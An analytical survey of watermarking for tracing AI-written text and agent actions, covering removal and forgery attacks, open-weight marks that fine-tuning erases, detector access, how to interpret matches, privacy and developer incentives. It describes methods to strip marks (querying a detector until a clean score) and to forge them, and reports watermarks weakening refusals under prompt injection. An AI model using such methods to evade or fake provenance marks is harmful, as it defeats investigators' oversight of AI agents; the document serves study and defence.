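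*CLUE-MARK* (2024), a paper on image watermarks, gives a separate, shorter proof that doesn't involve wandering. It shows that no watermark can be unnoticeable, reliable and perfectly robust at once. If nobody without the key can notice a watermark, images marked with two different keys must look equally good to everyone else, so replacing one with the other preserves quality. A perfectly robust detector would have to accept the replacement, but a reliable detector would have to reject it because it carries the wrong key's mark. The proof doesn't rule out a watermark that survives most changes.

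### Testing the two assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) gave the most thorough reply in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They first tested how quickly a text loses its connection with the original by asking language models which of two originals a text came from after up to 1,000 edits. The first model failed in 53 of 4,555 trials, and stronger models identified the correct original in all 53. The texts had evidently not changed enough from their originals for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

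Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested the attacker's ability to judge quality. The best automatic judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, scored about 77% against human verdicts on a measure that combines missed and false approvals. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of edits. When they ran complete attacks on three watermarks, 26% succeeded on average. Ten volunteers then compared a sample of the successful results with the originals and found that most were worse. The success rate was about 10% when only texts that had kept their quality were counted.

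These results show that the theorem's guarantee is some way from holding in practice, but they don't show that watermarks are safe. One rewriting method removed one of the three watermarks 75% of the time, even though the models could always identify which original each text came from. The 10% is also an average over good and bad methods, and an attacker would presumably use a good one. The best method against each watermark succeeded 18%, 23% and 49% of the time after human review.

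The choice of threshold also favoured the watermarks. An attack counted as successful only if the text scored below a level that about 2% of unmarked texts exceed. An investigator who wants a false positive rate of one in a million needs a much higher threshold, and an edited text would drop below it sooner. An attacker with access to the detector could also have checked the score throughout and stopped at the lowest point, which would have raised the average success rate before human review from 26% to 36%.

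Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make the attack viable. The judges they tested were models from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. A capable attacker in late 2026 would therefore probably succeed more often than they found, though it is hard to say how much more often.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a different objection, which applies to program code. To judge the quality of a changed program, the attacker would have to check that it still does exactly what was requested, and no general procedure can do that for every program. This is a sound objection to the theorem as stated. In practice, though, most programmers are satisfied with a program that passes a reasonable set of tests, and an attacker might be too.

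### Marks built into open weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can avoid an ordinary watermark without editing the text, because they also control the sampler and can choose one that adds no mark. A developer that wants the text to carry a mark anyway must build it into the model's parameters, or weights, before release.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) does this in the model's last layer, which multiplies the model's internal state *h* by a matrix *U* to get a raw score for every token. The developer keeps *U* private and publishes *U* + *ΔW* instead. Each token's score then includes a small extra amount from *ΔWh*, so any ordinary sampler produces marked text. The added matrix works like a fixed collection of green lists, and *h* determines which lists apply. The design groups contexts of similar meaning together so that a paraphrase will tend to favour the same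 tokens.

The detector compares how likely the text is under the two versions of the model:

*LLR* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log [*p*<sub>marked</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*) / *p*<sub>original</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*)]

where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. On unmodified models, this found at least 99% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Someone judging the evidence should know that the score has no universal p-value, because unmarked text from different sources typically scores differently. The tester has to set the threshold using text similar to the sample in question. The method also can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

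People who download a model often change it. They may store its weights at lower precision (quantization), delete the less important ones (pruning), merge it with another model or train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that no watermark then available remained detectable after such changes. Bakshi's group reports that OpenStamp is harder to erase than earlier watermarks.

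*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested OpenStamp on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. *OpenMarkX* (2025) has comparable figures for another built-in watermark, measured on Llama 3 8B at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Change to the model | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Quantization, or pruning of 30% | 86–95% |
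| OpenStamp | 500 steps of fine-tuning | 29% and 12% on the two models |
| OpenMark | 300 steps of fine-tuning | 54% |
| OpenMark | 900 steps | 41% |
| OpenMark | 1,500 steps | 17% |

Compression does fairly little damage to the watermark, but fine-tuning removes most of it. This is probably because fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities towards those of the new training text, which has no watermark, and nothing in the process preserves the old probabilities. The OpenMark tests used a general collection of instructions and answers that was not designed to remove the watermark. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its customer-service agent could therefore erase the watermark without knowing it was there.

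*MarkTune* (2025) reports more optimistic results. Its method trains the model to produce a stronger mark while keeping the text close to a high-quality reference, and the paper describes the mark as very robust both to edits that preserve meaning and to changes in the weights. The method builds on GaussMark, which adds random noise to some of the weights. In one of Bakshi and colleagues' test sets, GaussMark's detector found only 64% of marked texts from one unmodified model and 40% from another.

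*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) starts with a model that has learned to write watermarked text by imitating a watermarked model, and adds a variant of that training meant to make the watermark survive merging. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about two percentage points of the unmarked model's, so a durable watermark doesn't have to make a model much less capable. But the developer can't strengthen the watermark in copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can keep training them for as long as they like.

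### Why a forged mark is worse than a missing one

An investigator who finds no watermark is no worse off than before she tested for one. But a forged watermark leads her to a company whose model may have had nothing to do with the message, and she may then be less inclined to look elsewhere.

The simplest way to forge a watermarked text is to edit one that already carries the watermark. Suppose a Claude-like model writes the 200-token email from the green-list example, advising a customer to pay an invoice, and someone inserts the word "not". With a window of four, this disturbs about five positions, which each contributed an average of 0.15 extra green tokens. The excess falls from 30 to a little over 29, and *z* remains above 4. The detector would still link the email to the developer, although the model's advice has been reversed. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance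 and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, call this piggyback spoofing. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) mentions inserting hate speech as another example.

A forger can also study many marked texts and learn which tokens the key favours. Ji and colleagues cite work by Jovanović and colleagues, who queried a watermarked model and approximated its green-list rule well enough to produce new text that passed as marked. Such forgeries are far more serious because the model wrote no part of the message.

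The formal definition of an unforgeable watermark shows why this problem is so hard to solve. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) imagines an attacker who doesn't have the key but can request as many marked outputs as is practical. If *Q* is the set of those outputs and *τ* is the detector's threshold, the watermark is unforgeable when

Pr[Detect(*x*) > *τ* and *x* ∉ *Q*] ≤ a negligible amount

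for any text *x* that the attacker can produce. A genuine output with one changed word is no longer in *Q*. If the detector still accepts it, the attacker has succeeded. Any watermark that reliably survives even a single edit therefore fails this definition.

Window length involves a similar trade-off. The table below repeats the earlier calculation for different lengths, again with a quarter of the tokens changed at random. The last column assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

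| Preceding tokens in the window | Positions left intact | Green tokens above chance (originally 30) | *z* | Green lists a forger could have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 22.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 56% | 17 | 2.4 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 42% | 13 | 1.8 | 10 billion |
| 4 | 24% | 7 | 1.0 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

With no window, the same green list applies everywhere, so the mark survives editing well but a forger has only one list to learn. A longer window makes the lists much harder to learn but the mark much more fragile. The last column overstates the protection, because a forger can concentrate on common word combinations. Longer windows also make action watermarks more fragile. When Ji and colleagues deleted 30% of the steps, detection fell from 48% to 24% as the window grew from one action to three.

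### Defences against forging

Puccetti concludes that no existing method is both hard to remove and hard to forge. Signed metadata, for example, is hard to forge but easy to delete. Adding a watermark helps when the sender is honest, but a forger can still delete the signature and change a few words. The watermark remains, and the missing signature doesn't prove that anyone altered the text.

Feng and colleagues put two watermarks into the same text, one that survives edits and one that breaks easily. Both use a tournament like SynthID-Text's, with separate keys and different windows, and the rounds are split between them. The detector reports the text as intact if it finds both marks, and as tampered with if it finds only the durable one. In the invoice example, a tampering verdict would give the investigator reason not to blame the developer for the word "not". But correcting a few spelling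 mistakes can also break the fragile mark, so the verdict doesn't show that anyone changed the meaning. The two marks also have to share the same limited choice of words, which is a particular problem in short messages.

Other researchers want the mark to respond to changes in meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework* describes a design that uses a model trained to detect changes that distort the meaning and ignore harmless rewording. This would be ideal for detecting an inserted "not", but it depends on the model detecting every change that matters, and a different account number in a payment request might barely alter the general meaning.

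A developer can make a watermark's pattern harder for forgers to learn by choosing at random among several keys, as *Mitigating Watermark Forgery* proposes. The samples a forger collects then follow several patterns instead of one. Puccetti describes a cryptographic design by Christ and colleagues in which nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish marked text from unmarked text, even after many queries. This should prevent forgers from learning the pattern at all, since anyone who had learned it could use it to tell the two apart. Neither method prevents someone from editing a genuine marked text.

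A developer that keeps its outputs can also check a suspected forgery by searching its logs for the disputed text. If it finds a close match, it can show which words someone changed. Finding no match is less convincing to outsiders, because only the developer can search the logs and it has an incentive not to find the message.

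## Checking for a mark and reading the result

Outsiders depend on developers to test for watermarks, just as they do to search logs. Each developer keeps its own secret key, so a test for Claude's mark can't show whether GPT or Gemini wrote a text. Someone who receives a suspicious email has to guess which company to ask and then persuade it to run the test.

### Who can run a test today

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access. Anthropic also admits some business customers that must check their own Claude output to comply with EU law, and it plans to widen access. The list follows from the company's commitments under an EU code of practice, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether an American police department would qualify. Ordinary victims,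 such as a shop that has received fake reviews, aren't on the list and would need help from somebody who is. Anthropic also has a free public checker, but it reads signed metadata in files, which the text of an email or web form doesn't have.

Only researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's text detector, and the company decides case by case. Rijo reports that OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the detector off the public web. By contrast, the company launched a public page for checking images in May 2026 and extended it to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

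In October, Google opened a detection website to anyone who signs in. The site finds the marks that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao put in images, video and sound, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Apple will join them soon, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). The site doesn't accept text, although Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024.

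*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, EUobserver, December 2, 2026) describes big technology companies as struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal underlies several of today's text watermarks, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

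The error rates partly justify the companies' caution. A picture has far more room for a mark than a paragraph does. Rijo cites a test in which Google DeepMind's researchers detected 99.72% of marked images after the worst alterations they tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's text detector caught about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, at a false positive rate of 1%. Both figures come from the companies, but the difference is too large to be an accident of testing. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested thirteen companies' tools for pictures and concluded that even these need work.

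### Secret, public or shared detection

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their keys secret and let only approved people query their detectors. The main argument for restricting access is that a detector helps an attacker decide when to stop editing. The 200-token email from the green-list example scores *z* = 4.2, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate reports a match above 2.33. A spammer who repeatedly changes five tokens at random and queries the detector would get a clean result after about five rounds, with about 23 tokens changed. Without the detector, the spammer would have to guess when to stop, and would probably damage the text more to be safe.

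Google's site sets daily limits and bans bulk checks by software. These limits should slow a forger who needs thousands of queries to work out which words a key favours. They do little to stop someone removing a mark, because five queries look like ordinary use. The 2024 Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* listed reverse engineering among the risks of a widely available detector.

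This arrangement is weak because the accused runs the test. In the Philadelphia case, the police would have had to ask the company that sent the tip whether the tip was its own. A company with something to hide could report no match, or set a threshold that short texts rarely reach. A court could instead appoint an expert, bound to secrecy, to run the detector. The developer could publish a hash of its key beforehand, so that the expert can check that the developer has handed over the right key. Nobody can recover the key from the hash.

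Publishing the key would remove the conflict of interest. Anyone could run the test on their own computer without showing the text to a company, and a police force could build the test into its tip form. But the same key would let anyone produce marked text. A prankster could put Claude's mark on thousands of messages that Claude never wrote, and a match would then be very weak evidence that Claude wrote something. Someone who wanted to remove the mark could also see which words carried it and replace only those.

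Publishing the software without the key is much safer, and Google has done this for SynthID-Text. Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release textGrain's code too. Researchers can then look for flaws in the method, and other companies can use it to mark their own models' text, but neither can test a text for OpenAI's mark without the key.

In principle, a developer could use a pair of keys, as in a digital signature, with a private key that embeds the mark and a public key that can only detect it. People couldn't use the public key to forge marks, but they could still edit a genuine marked text or use the detector to check that they had removed the mark. This scheme would also need longer texts, because a digital signature is several hundred bits long and a short message doesn't have that much entropy.

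A service shared by many developers would solve a different problem, that of knowing whom to ask. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies all running the same open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, for their customers. If each company marks its output with its own key, a reader who wants to check one post has to try a hundred detectors. Even if every company obeyed the law, the reader would have no practical way to recognise the text.

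Developers could build a shared service in several ways. One organisation could hold all the keys, which would be quick and simple, but a single break-in would expose every mark. The organisation could instead forward each text to every developer and collect the answers. Each developer would keep its own keys, but dozens of companies would see a text that might be confidential. Developers could also embed a common mark alongside their own, so that a single test would show whether any participating model helped write the text. That would be enough for a detective who only wants to know whether to look for a developer with evidence. But a leak at one company would compromise the common mark for all of them, and both marks would have to be embedded in the same limited choice of words.

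A shared text service seems worth building for fraud and spam, where victims often have plenty of text but don't know which model produced it. Google's site shows that competitors can agree on a shared service for pictures. A text service would also have to handle the false matches caused by testing many keys at once.

### One message and fifty keys

Suppose a person types a message and a shared service tests it against the keys of 50 developers, each at a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that a particular key gives no match is 0.99. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61. The service will therefore name at least one innocent developer with a probability of

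1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%.

With the hundred keys in Hof's example, the figure is 63%. The problem remains even if one of the 50 developers' models wrote the message, because the other 49 keys can still give false matches. The service would then often return two names or, if the real mark was too weak to find, only a wrong one.

The usual correction is to divide the permitted false-positive rate among the tests. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each of the 50 detectors can have a rate of at most 0.02%, which raises the threshold from *z* = 2.33 to about 3.54. If 65% of a marked text's tokens are green, as in the earlier example, the average marked text needs about 60 tokens to reach the lower threshold and about 140 to reach the higher one.

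An investigator who writes to the companies one by one has the same problem. If 30 companies find nothing and the next one reports a match, she has run 31 tests, although the last company knows only about its own. She should correct for all 31 before treating the match as evidence.

### How often a match is right

An investigator who gets a match needs to know what share of such matches really come from the model. That depends not only on the detector's error rates but also on how common the model's texts are among those she tests. If *π* is the share of texts that come from the model, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of matches that are right is

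*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose a police force tests 10,000 messages, and 200 of them come from one model. A detector that catches 80% finds 160 of these. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, or 98, so about 62% of its 258 matches are right. If the senders have edited the messages and the detector catches only 17%, it finds 34 and still wrongly flags 98, so only about 26% of its matches are right.

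The 80% and 17% are figures OpenAI published for texts of different lengths. The table also includes some other assumptions. The stricter detector is based on the lower end of Mistral's results for its own watermark.

| Situation | Texts from the model before the test | Catch rate | False positive rate | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| Edited text | 2% | 17% | 1% | 26% |
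| Stricter detector | 2% | 91% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Other evidence makes the model an even bet | 50% | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| The same, with edited text | 50% | 17% | 1% | 94% |

The last two rows show why a watermark works better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. If server records or an informant already make it as likely as not that the message came from GPT, even a weak detector can make the case fairly strong. A second match raises the 62% to about 99% if the same sender wrote both messages, neither was edited and the detector's errors on them are independent.

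A negative result changes the probability much less than a match does. If the text is unedited, the chance that the message came from the model falls from 2% to 0.4%. If the text has been edited, the chance falls only to 1.7%, so a negative result is almost no evidence that the message came from elsewhere.

Some published figures are too incomplete to use in this formula. In 2024, The Decoder reported that insiders considered OpenAI's unreleased text watermark 99.9% effective with enough text. To use that number, an investigator would also need to know how much text is enough and how often the detector flags text that the model didn't write.

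It also helps to get the score instead of a yes or no. A text that barely passes the threshold is much weaker evidence than one that scores six standard deviations above average, but a user of OpenAI's detector learns only that it found a mark. Anthropic says its test gives the likelihood that Claude partly wrote a text. Nobody can calculate that probability from the text alone, because it also depends on *π*. An investigator who receives a percentage should therefore ask what share of Claude texts was assumed in the calculation.

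### What a match doesn't prove

Even a correct match may not mean the model wrote the message. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The press coverage is less clear about how much editing is enough to leave the mark. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that the mark flags text Claude only proofread, and *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) warns that this can happen.

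The green-list arithmetic suggests that light corrections would rarely produce a match. Suppose a person writes a letter of 800 tokens and the model chooses 40 of the tokens in the corrected version. That adds about 6 green tokens to the 400 expected by chance, for a *z* of only 0.4. But if the person asks for a smoother style and the model chooses half of the tokens, the surplus is 60 and *z* is 4.2. The detector would then report a clear match, even though the content and half of the words are the person's own. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues more generally that such marks cover both too much and too little, even when nobody is trying to defeat them.

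A match shows that a model probably chose many of the words, but it doesn't show that an agent sent them, because a person may have copied them from a chat window into an email. This may not matter for a spam complaint, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to establish that an agent acted on its own. If the owner of a hacked server finds a ransom note with Claude's mark, Claude probably wrote the note, but somebody else may have carried out the break-in. Evidence of who broke in would have to come from the commands in the server's log.

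The mark also doesn't show which customer ran the model or whether the mark itself was forged. Finding the message in the developer's logs would settle most of these doubts, so a watermark helps an investigation mainly by giving one developer a good reason to search its logs.

### The risk to people's privacy

Records of where content came from can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary film-maker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to the signed metadata of every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad. Her name is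 still in the file, although she hasn't used AI at any point.

Two of the report's other concerns about C2PA, the industry standard for signed metadata in media files, also apply to agents. A government could require creators to attach their identity before they publish anything, and the standard already allows this. People who check content may also leave a record of what they were interested in.

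The text watermarks now in use contain much less information, which partly answers the objection. A mark that only means "Claude" could not have exposed the film-maker. WITNESS itself supports some provenance rules. In its comments on a draft of the EU's code of practice, it proposed separating information about tools and models, which should be mandatory, from information about people, which companies should protect by default. Companies would be allowed to delete personal details from a record when the person asked or when the details weren't necessary.

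Agent tracing could follow the same division. A signed web request could name the model and the provider, while the provider kept the customer's name in its records until a court or another legal process required disclosure. This would protect people from careless default settings but not from a government that demanded the names. The more reliably companies can trace an account, the more useful their records are to such a government.

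Checking a text for a watermark creates its own privacy problem, because the text has to go to whoever holds the key. A police force that sent Anthropic every tip it received would be giving a private company the names of suspects and informants. Google's site deletes files after testing them but keeps a signature of each for 24 hours, according to Rijo. People can check signed metadata privately on their own computers.

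Techdirt also objects that the label "some AI was used" doesn't distinguish people who use AI to deceive from those who need help with writing, such as disabled people and people working in a second language. Restricted access to detectors gives these writers some protection, because an employer can't casually test a job application. Wider access would help more victims but also expose more of these writers. Anthropic's list already includes educational organisations, so some students could face questions about a text that Claude only polished. The harm should be small if the school responds to a match by asking how the student used Claude, but it could be serious if the school treats the match as proof of cheating.

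### A checklist for an investigator

1. Save the complete original message with its headers, timestamps and server records before anyone forwards or reformats it.
2. Check for signed metadata and signed requests first, since these can be tested without a developer's help.
3. Ask the likely providers to preserve their logs straight away. A watermark test can wait, but a provider may delete its logs.
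4. Count the tokens of free prose. With fewer than about 200, look for other messages from the same sender and test them together.
5. Before testing, write down which developers you suspect, why, and roughly how likely each one is.
6. Send only the passages you need. You can blank out names, because each gap spoils the mark only at the next few tokens.
7. Ask for the score, the false positive rate and the catch rate for texts of that length and type. Keep a list of every key tested, including those that gave no match.
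8. If you get a match, ask that developer to search its logs for the text and compare the wording. Don't name the company or a customer publicly on the strength of the mark alone.
9. If you get no match, keep the developer on your list unless the text was long, unedited and from a model that marks its output by default.

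## Why developers avoid traceability and what makes them accept it

An investigator can find a mark only if somebody embedded it, and before 2026 most developers chose not to embed one. OpenAI had a working text watermark for years without releasing it.

### OpenAI's watermark, 2022 to 2026

Scott Aaronson proposed his watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI, and the company built a prototype. But the detection tool it released in January 2023 was a classifier that looked for the typical style of AI text instead of an embedded mark. Nemecek and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

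The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's unreleased watermark in August 2024. According to OODA Loop's summary, staff had argued about the project for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," an insider told the newspaper. Employees were torn between the company's promise of transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys OpenAI conducted in April 2023. In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to cause false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. These results are compatible because detection mostly helps people who receive AI text, while the drawbacks fall on people who write with ChatGPT, whom OpenAI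 depends on for its business.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. According to Search Engine Journal, it warned that anyone could defeat the watermark by having another AI model reword the text. It also worried about widespread false accusations and about people who write English as a second language. The known bias against those writers comes from classifiers, which tend to mistake a limited vocabulary for machine writing. Nemecek and colleagues note that this finding doesn't carry over directly to watermark detectors, which check for a key and ignore style. But a correct match could still embarrass someone who used AI only for help with their English.

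OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content in 2026. In August it cited that commitment when it said it aimed to extend its marks beyond images and audio. The textGrain watermark followed in October, and OpenAI presented it as a response to the EU AI Act. According to Rijo, the company said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch".

Rewording could still defeat the mark, as OpenAI had complained in 2024. But the law had changed, and OpenAI's main rivals had to obey it too. The default was limited to the EU, which also suggests that the law was the deciding factor.

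### Users who leave

The survey's prediction was tested in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would mark all text from new Claude models, with no way to opt out. OpenAI announced its narrower plan almost two months later. Thousands of people joined online discussions within days of Anthropic's announcement, Nemecek and colleagues report, and journalists found users cancelling their subscriptions. A GitHub tool that supposedly removed the mark collected more than 10,000 stars (bookmarks) within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

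These reports don't show how many customers Anthropic lost. Giving a star takes little effort, and people who complain about a product often keep using it. Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024 with far less public attention, so the reaction probably depends a good deal on how people hear about a mark and what they think it does.

Some users objected that anyone could remove the watermark, while others objected that it was impossible to avoid. Nemecek and colleagues say such confusion arises because users have nothing they can check. They recommend that developers publish paired outputs, generated with and without the watermark, and say how strongly they apply it. This would take developers little effort and could calm some of the customers they fear losing.

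### Blame for traced harm

Suppose two developers' agents each send 100 fraudulent messages, but only the first developer marks its text. If investigators trace 40 of the marked messages, the first developer will be named in 40 complaints and the second in none. A developer that expects this has a reason not to mark its text. The evidence for this motive is indirect, since the reasons OpenAI gave in 2024 concerned accuracy, evasion and fairness, and a company is unlikely to say publicly that it wants to avoid blame.

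A watermark match doesn't make the developer liable. Anthropic says that its watermark has no effect on legal responsibility for a text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) concluded that the configurations it tested fall short of the standard courts require. The greater danger for a developer is that a match leads a court to demand the developer's logs, which can show the agent's whole run.

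The developer has those logs whether or not it marks its output, so refusing to mark protects it mainly when nobody would otherwise think to ask the developer, as in Philadelphia. Restricting access to the detector provides some of the same protection, which gives developers a reason to keep detectors private beyond the security reasons they state.

### Engineering cost

Text watermarks add little operating overhead. Anthropic reports that they have a negligible effect on speed and use no extra tokens, and InfoQ (2026) says that the mark does not change API prices.

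Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, makes watermarking harder. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them in a single pass. A watermark has to control the random draws without disrupting this process, or the developer loses speed or part of the signal. Parimi, Ropers and colleagues (2026) at Meta designed their TextSeal watermark to work with speculative decoding and report no computing overhead when the model runs. Mistral also supports it. Developers can therefore avoid most of these losses by adopting a published method.

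The remaining work is administrative: protecting the keys, running the detector, vetting applicants and adding the mark to older models. Regional rules complicate this. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI does limit it for ChatGPT and Codex, but a developer selling access through an API may not know where its customers' readers are.

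Marking actions costs more because AgentMark has the model list probabilities at every step, which uses extra tokens. The software around the agent also has to record the agent's options. API customers usually write or choose that software, so the model's developer can't simply switch the mark on for everyone.

### Whether marked text is worse

Anthropic promised that its watermark wouldn't change the quality of Claude's writing. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) replied that a tool mustn't "sacrifice an iota of clarity" to record where a text came from. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* argues similarly that "overcast" and "grey" differ slightly in meaning, so a watermark that favours one may keep the model from using the best word.

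But an unmarked model doesn't always choose the best word either. When two words both have a substantial probability, the sampler picks between them at random. ArentFox Schiff's objection fits a green-list watermark, which changes the average odds, better than the unbiased kind Anthropic describes.

In the largest test of whether watermarking affects answer quality, Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and others unmarked ones, across nearly twenty million live responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In a separate controlled study, human raters who compared watermarked and unmarked answers side by side found no difference in quality. Google ran the live test itself and published only totals. It also used the unbiased version of the watermark, which in theory leaves average quality unchanged.

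Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University checked this independently. They gave two open-weight models 500 questions and 364 programming problems and generated answers with and without SynthID-Text. They also generated a second unwatermarked set with different random numbers to see how much two ordinary runs differ.

| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity (how surprising another model finds the text) with the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
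| Change in perplexity from new random numbers alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Marked answers' win rate, judged by another model | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens, 1% false positives | 39% | 39% |

On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than a new set of random numbers did. On code, Llama's score fell by 3.1 percentage points, too much to be due to chance, while Gemma's did not fall. The low detection rates are arguably a bigger problem for tracing than the changes in quality.

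Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, says that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with the major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). That is reassuring for essays and emails, but an agent's tool call is usually much shorter.

### Whether a marked agent acts differently

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026, tested this on six models by comparing runs with and without the unbiased version of SynthID-Text. It measured whether the models called the right tools with the right details and whether they refused harmful requests. Some tests included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

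The watermark changed how often tool calls were correct and weakened some refusals under prompt injection. The size of the effect depended on the model and the key. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than adjusting the temperature setting did.

Lasso warns that an overall score can hide such changes. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 tool calls right without the mark. If the mark turns 40 right calls wrong and 40 wrong calls right, the score stays the same, but 80 calls have different outcomes. Some differences are normal, since two unmarked runs also differ. Losing refusals is more worrying because an attacker needs the agent to fail only once.

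Tool calls are repetitive, which may explain why the key matters. The few tokens just before a tool's name are often identical in every call, so the watermark computes the same seed each time. Suppose the model would pick the right tool 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%. With a long SynthID-Text tournament, about 90% of keys would make it pick the right tool nearly every time, and the rest would make it pick the wrong one nearly every time. The average accuracy over all keys is still 90%, consistent with the theory, but a company that uses a single key could end up with one that nearly always leads to the wrong tool.

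Refusals may also depend on how the software fills the window at the start of a response. In the version that *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) uses to test medical answers, the first four tokens carry no mark because the window isn't full yet, so the key couldn't affect the opening words of a refusal. It could in a version that fills the window from the user's prompt.

Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it gains when customers worry about how agents behave. Mistral has the opposite interest, and reports no significant difference on agent benchmarks with its own watermark. Both may be right, because Mistral's design picks among several sets of keys, so a key that happens to cause problems wouldn't affect every request. The closest independent evidence is the code results from Nemecek and colleagues, which also show an effect on one model but not on another. Those results don't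 cover tool calls or refusals.

A developer could avoid much of this risk by testing candidate keys on its own agents and rejecting any that did harm. It could also leave tool names unmarked, which would hardly weaken detection because outsiders rarely see them. Anthropic says it already omits the mark where a different term would break the code.

Behavioural watermarks are meant to affect an agent's choices, so the same objection applies more strongly to them. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) compared two of them, AgentMark and AgentWM, with an unmarked agent on data, business and social tasks and reported that both lowered performance somewhat. AgentMark's own tests had shown almost no loss. Neither result is independent, because *LoRo-Mark* presents a rival design, so a developer would probably want to test the mark on its own agent before trusting either.

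### Users' privacy

Many Claude users suspected that the watermark secretly identified them. Similar suspicions arose before Claude had a watermark, when people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025. OpenAI said they were a by-product of training. Anthropic has promised that Claude's watermark adds no hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a character-by-character inspection that found none. Outsiders can't run a similar check on the promise that the watermark doesn't identify users, because that depends on how Anthropic assigns its keys.

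An independent auditor could settle the matter by inspecting the key system. Nemecek and colleagues point out that other security-critical industries audit their keys, but no accredited body audits watermark keys.

A tracer loses fairly little if the mark leaves out the customer's name, since the provider's logs can supply it. A developer that put customers' identities into every email would give its users a much better reason to leave.

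### Resellers and operators

Developers at least want credit for their models. A reseller or an operator may prefer that nobody knows which model it uses.

The simplest reason is money. Suppose a reseller charges $10 for output from a well-known model that costs it $8. If it secretly substitutes a model that costs $1, its profit rises from $2 to $9. Many services failed the identity checks described earlier, which suggests that this temptation is real. A reseller that supplies the genuine model may also want to hide which model it uses, because a customer who learns that an expensive "proprietary" assistant is mostly Claude might go to Anthropic directly. An operator that doesn't disclose its supplier can also switch to a cheaper one without explaining the change.

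Companies that publish AI text also have a reason to avoid traceability. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli, of the University of Cambridge, said people engage significantly less with media once they know AI made it. A marketing firm that believes this would rather buy unmarked text.

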